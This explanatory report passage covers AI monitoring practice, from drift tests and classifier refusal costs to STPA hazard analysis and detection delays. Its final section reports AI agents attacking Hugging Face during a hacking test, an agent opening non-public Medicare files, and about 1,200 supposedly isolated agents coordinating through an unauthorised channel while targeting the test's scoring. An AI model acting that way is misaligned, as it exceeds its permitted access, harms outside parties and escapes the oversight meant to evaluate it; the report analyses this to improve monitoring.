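Reviews of monitoring practice suggest that companies mostly compare samples of data and set thresholds. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources. Among the methods listed for detecting changes in input data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test appears in 19 sources, KL divergence in 12, and a cumulative sum, the statistic behind the CUSUM chart, in one.

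The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples, such as last year's order values and this week's. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each sample that lies below it, and its result is the largest difference between those shares. With n orders in each sample, a test with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm when this difference exceeds about

1.36 × √(2/n).

The limit falls from 19 percentage points with 100 orders in each sample to 0.19 points with a million, so a large company will get alarms about changes too small to matter. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that tests 50 inputs to a model every day at the 5% level should expect two or three a day when nothing has changed.

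*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers get too many alerts from tests for changes in a model's data unless they know enough about the business to set the thresholds well. For example, a test may raise an alarm when a website's log shows a sudden drop in visits from younger users. The alarm is the same whatever the cause, but the right response differs. The company may have run an advertising campaign for older shoppers, which calls for no action. A competitor may have held a sale, which calls for retraining the model, or the software that records visits may have broken, which calls for repairing the data.

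Engineers often respond by writing their own rules, such as an alert whenever the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. Leest and colleagues report that the reasons for these rules may be recorded only in chat messages or personal notes. When the engineer who wrote the rule leaves, the remaining staff may not know whether the 10% threshold still makes sense.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) covers systems in real use and draws on 94 sources, including 39 websites for monitoring tools. It sorts the ways of detecting a problem into nine categories, including thresholds, fixed rules, statistical tests and language models that judge other models' answers. It has no category for sequential tests or control charts.

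These methods may still be in use, because a control chart could be classed as a threshold or a statistical test. The review also leaves out methods tested only on benchmarks or in simulations, including much of the recent work on e-processes. It is therefore better evidence of what companies use than of what researchers have developed.

Little published evidence supports most of the tools in use. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 provide no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report tests in live production. The monitoring company Sentry claims its product helps teams resolve incidents 20–30% faster, but Naveed and colleagues class this as a claim without formal evaluation. A buyer who doesn't know a monitor's power and false alarm rate can't calculate what share of its alarms will be real.

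The evidence from hospitals is also limited. The clinical control-chart studies described earlier relied on simulations and stored records. Naveed and colleagues cite a review by Andersen and colleagues that found little empirical evidence or practical guidance on monitoring AI performance in healthcare.

Practitioners complain most about the work that follows an alarm. In the 2026 review, 31 sources report difficulty tracing a fault to its cause, 30 report problems with skills or with deciding who is responsible, and 15 mention missing or late labels. Suppose the shop's delivery chart raises an alarm after four and a half days, nobody reads it for two days, and finding the fault takes another three. Customers receive extra wrong answers for nine and a half days. A chart twice as fast would cut this only to seven and a quarter days.

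### What AI developers have published

AI companies can see far more of their models' activity than their customers can, and some have published their monitoring methods. Anthropic's Clio tool finds broad patterns in how people use the company's models. Rao and colleagues note that it can't establish what a user intended and that its findings may not apply to other companies' systems. An overseer could use such a tool to discover unexpected uses, but it doesn't provide a false alarm rate for any particular harm.

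A second method is to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI call early results promising but say more research is needed on how to build monitors that do this. They expect developers to accept a "monitorability tax", for example by deploying a slightly less capable model whose reasoning remains useful to a monitor.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filters for harmful requests and answers. The filters raised the share of real traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests, and increased the computing power needed to run it by 23.7%. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a million requests would include only 100 harmful ones, so at least 3,700 of the extra refusals would be mistakes.

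The same paper reports about 3,000 hours of attempts to break an earlier version. No tester found a method that by itself made the model answer most of the forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But the refusal figure comes from a later version, so the two results describe different monitors. Neither result measures the share of harmful requests in real traffic that gets through, which would require finding the ones the filters missed.

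Outsiders have trouble checking what companies report. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. Rao and colleagues also cite Klyman's finding that developers disclose little about how they respond when users break their policies. The shop could therefore know that its supplier has a monitor without knowing what the supplier does after an alarm.

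### Treating an organisation as a set of control loops

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find ways a system can become unsafe even when every part works as designed. STPA treats people and machines as controllers. Each gives instructions, receives feedback, and acts on assumptions about the process it controls. At an AI company, engineers control the model, managers control the engineers, and a regulator may control the company.

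An analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the conditions that could cause them. At the shop, one loss would be a stranger receiving a customer's address, which could happen if the agent sends messages that nobody has checked. The analyst then draws the control loops. The team can suspend the agent and gets feedback from the monitor and customers' complaints.

For each instruction, the analyst considers four ways it could lead to harm:

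- The team doesn't suspend the agent while it is leaking addresses.
- The team suspends the agent halfway through moving a customer's records, leaving them incomplete.
- The team suspends the agent only after the leak is over.
- The team ends the suspension before anyone has fixed the fault.

Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen. The team might leave a leaking agent running because the monitor missed the leak, because the monitor sent its alarm to an employee on holiday, or because the team believed that last week's software update had solved the problem. A more sensitive monitor wouldn't help in the last two cases.

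*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published safety case for an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak sensitive information. Mylius derived a list of unsafe instructions and traced some of them to possible causes, including ones that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside capability thresholds and model evaluations.

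This is a worked example, so it doesn't show that companies using STPA have fewer incidents. STPA also doesn't estimate probabilities. An overseer can use it to find that an alarm might go to someone on holiday, but would need records or drills to learn how often that happens.

### Detection delays in the 2026 incidents

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how long detection can take. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In the other incident, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files on June 18, and the company learned of it in August.

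| Incident | From the start of the incident to OpenAI's discovery |
|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 days |
| Access to Medicare files | 44 to 74 days |

OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim disclosed it. By then, in STPA's terms, any instruction to stop the attack would have come too late, though OpenAI could still contain the agents and prevent another attack.

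Delays this long aren't mathematically necessary. A control chart needs hundreds of cases to detect a modest rise in an error rate, but a single connection can reveal a breach by an agent that should never reach outside systems. Suppose a real breach always leaves a record, and a logging fault produces a false one once in a million test runs. A single record then has a likelihood ratio of a million, or 13.8 nats, well above the delivery chart's threshold of 9.21. The rest of the delay depends on whether the company keeps the record, whether a monitor or a person reads it, and whether anyone recognises what it means.

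METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the Hugging Face attack. A monitor that judges each agent separately could miss this kind of coordination, and any calculation that treats the agents as independent would be wrong. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, so the scoring meant to measure their behaviour had become one of their targets.

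A deadline like the one in Article 73 would have done little to shorten either delay. If it had covered the Medicare incident, the 15 days would have started in August, at least six weeks after the agent opened the files. The two delays also can't be used to estimate a typical one, because the table leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed, and those have longer delays than either.
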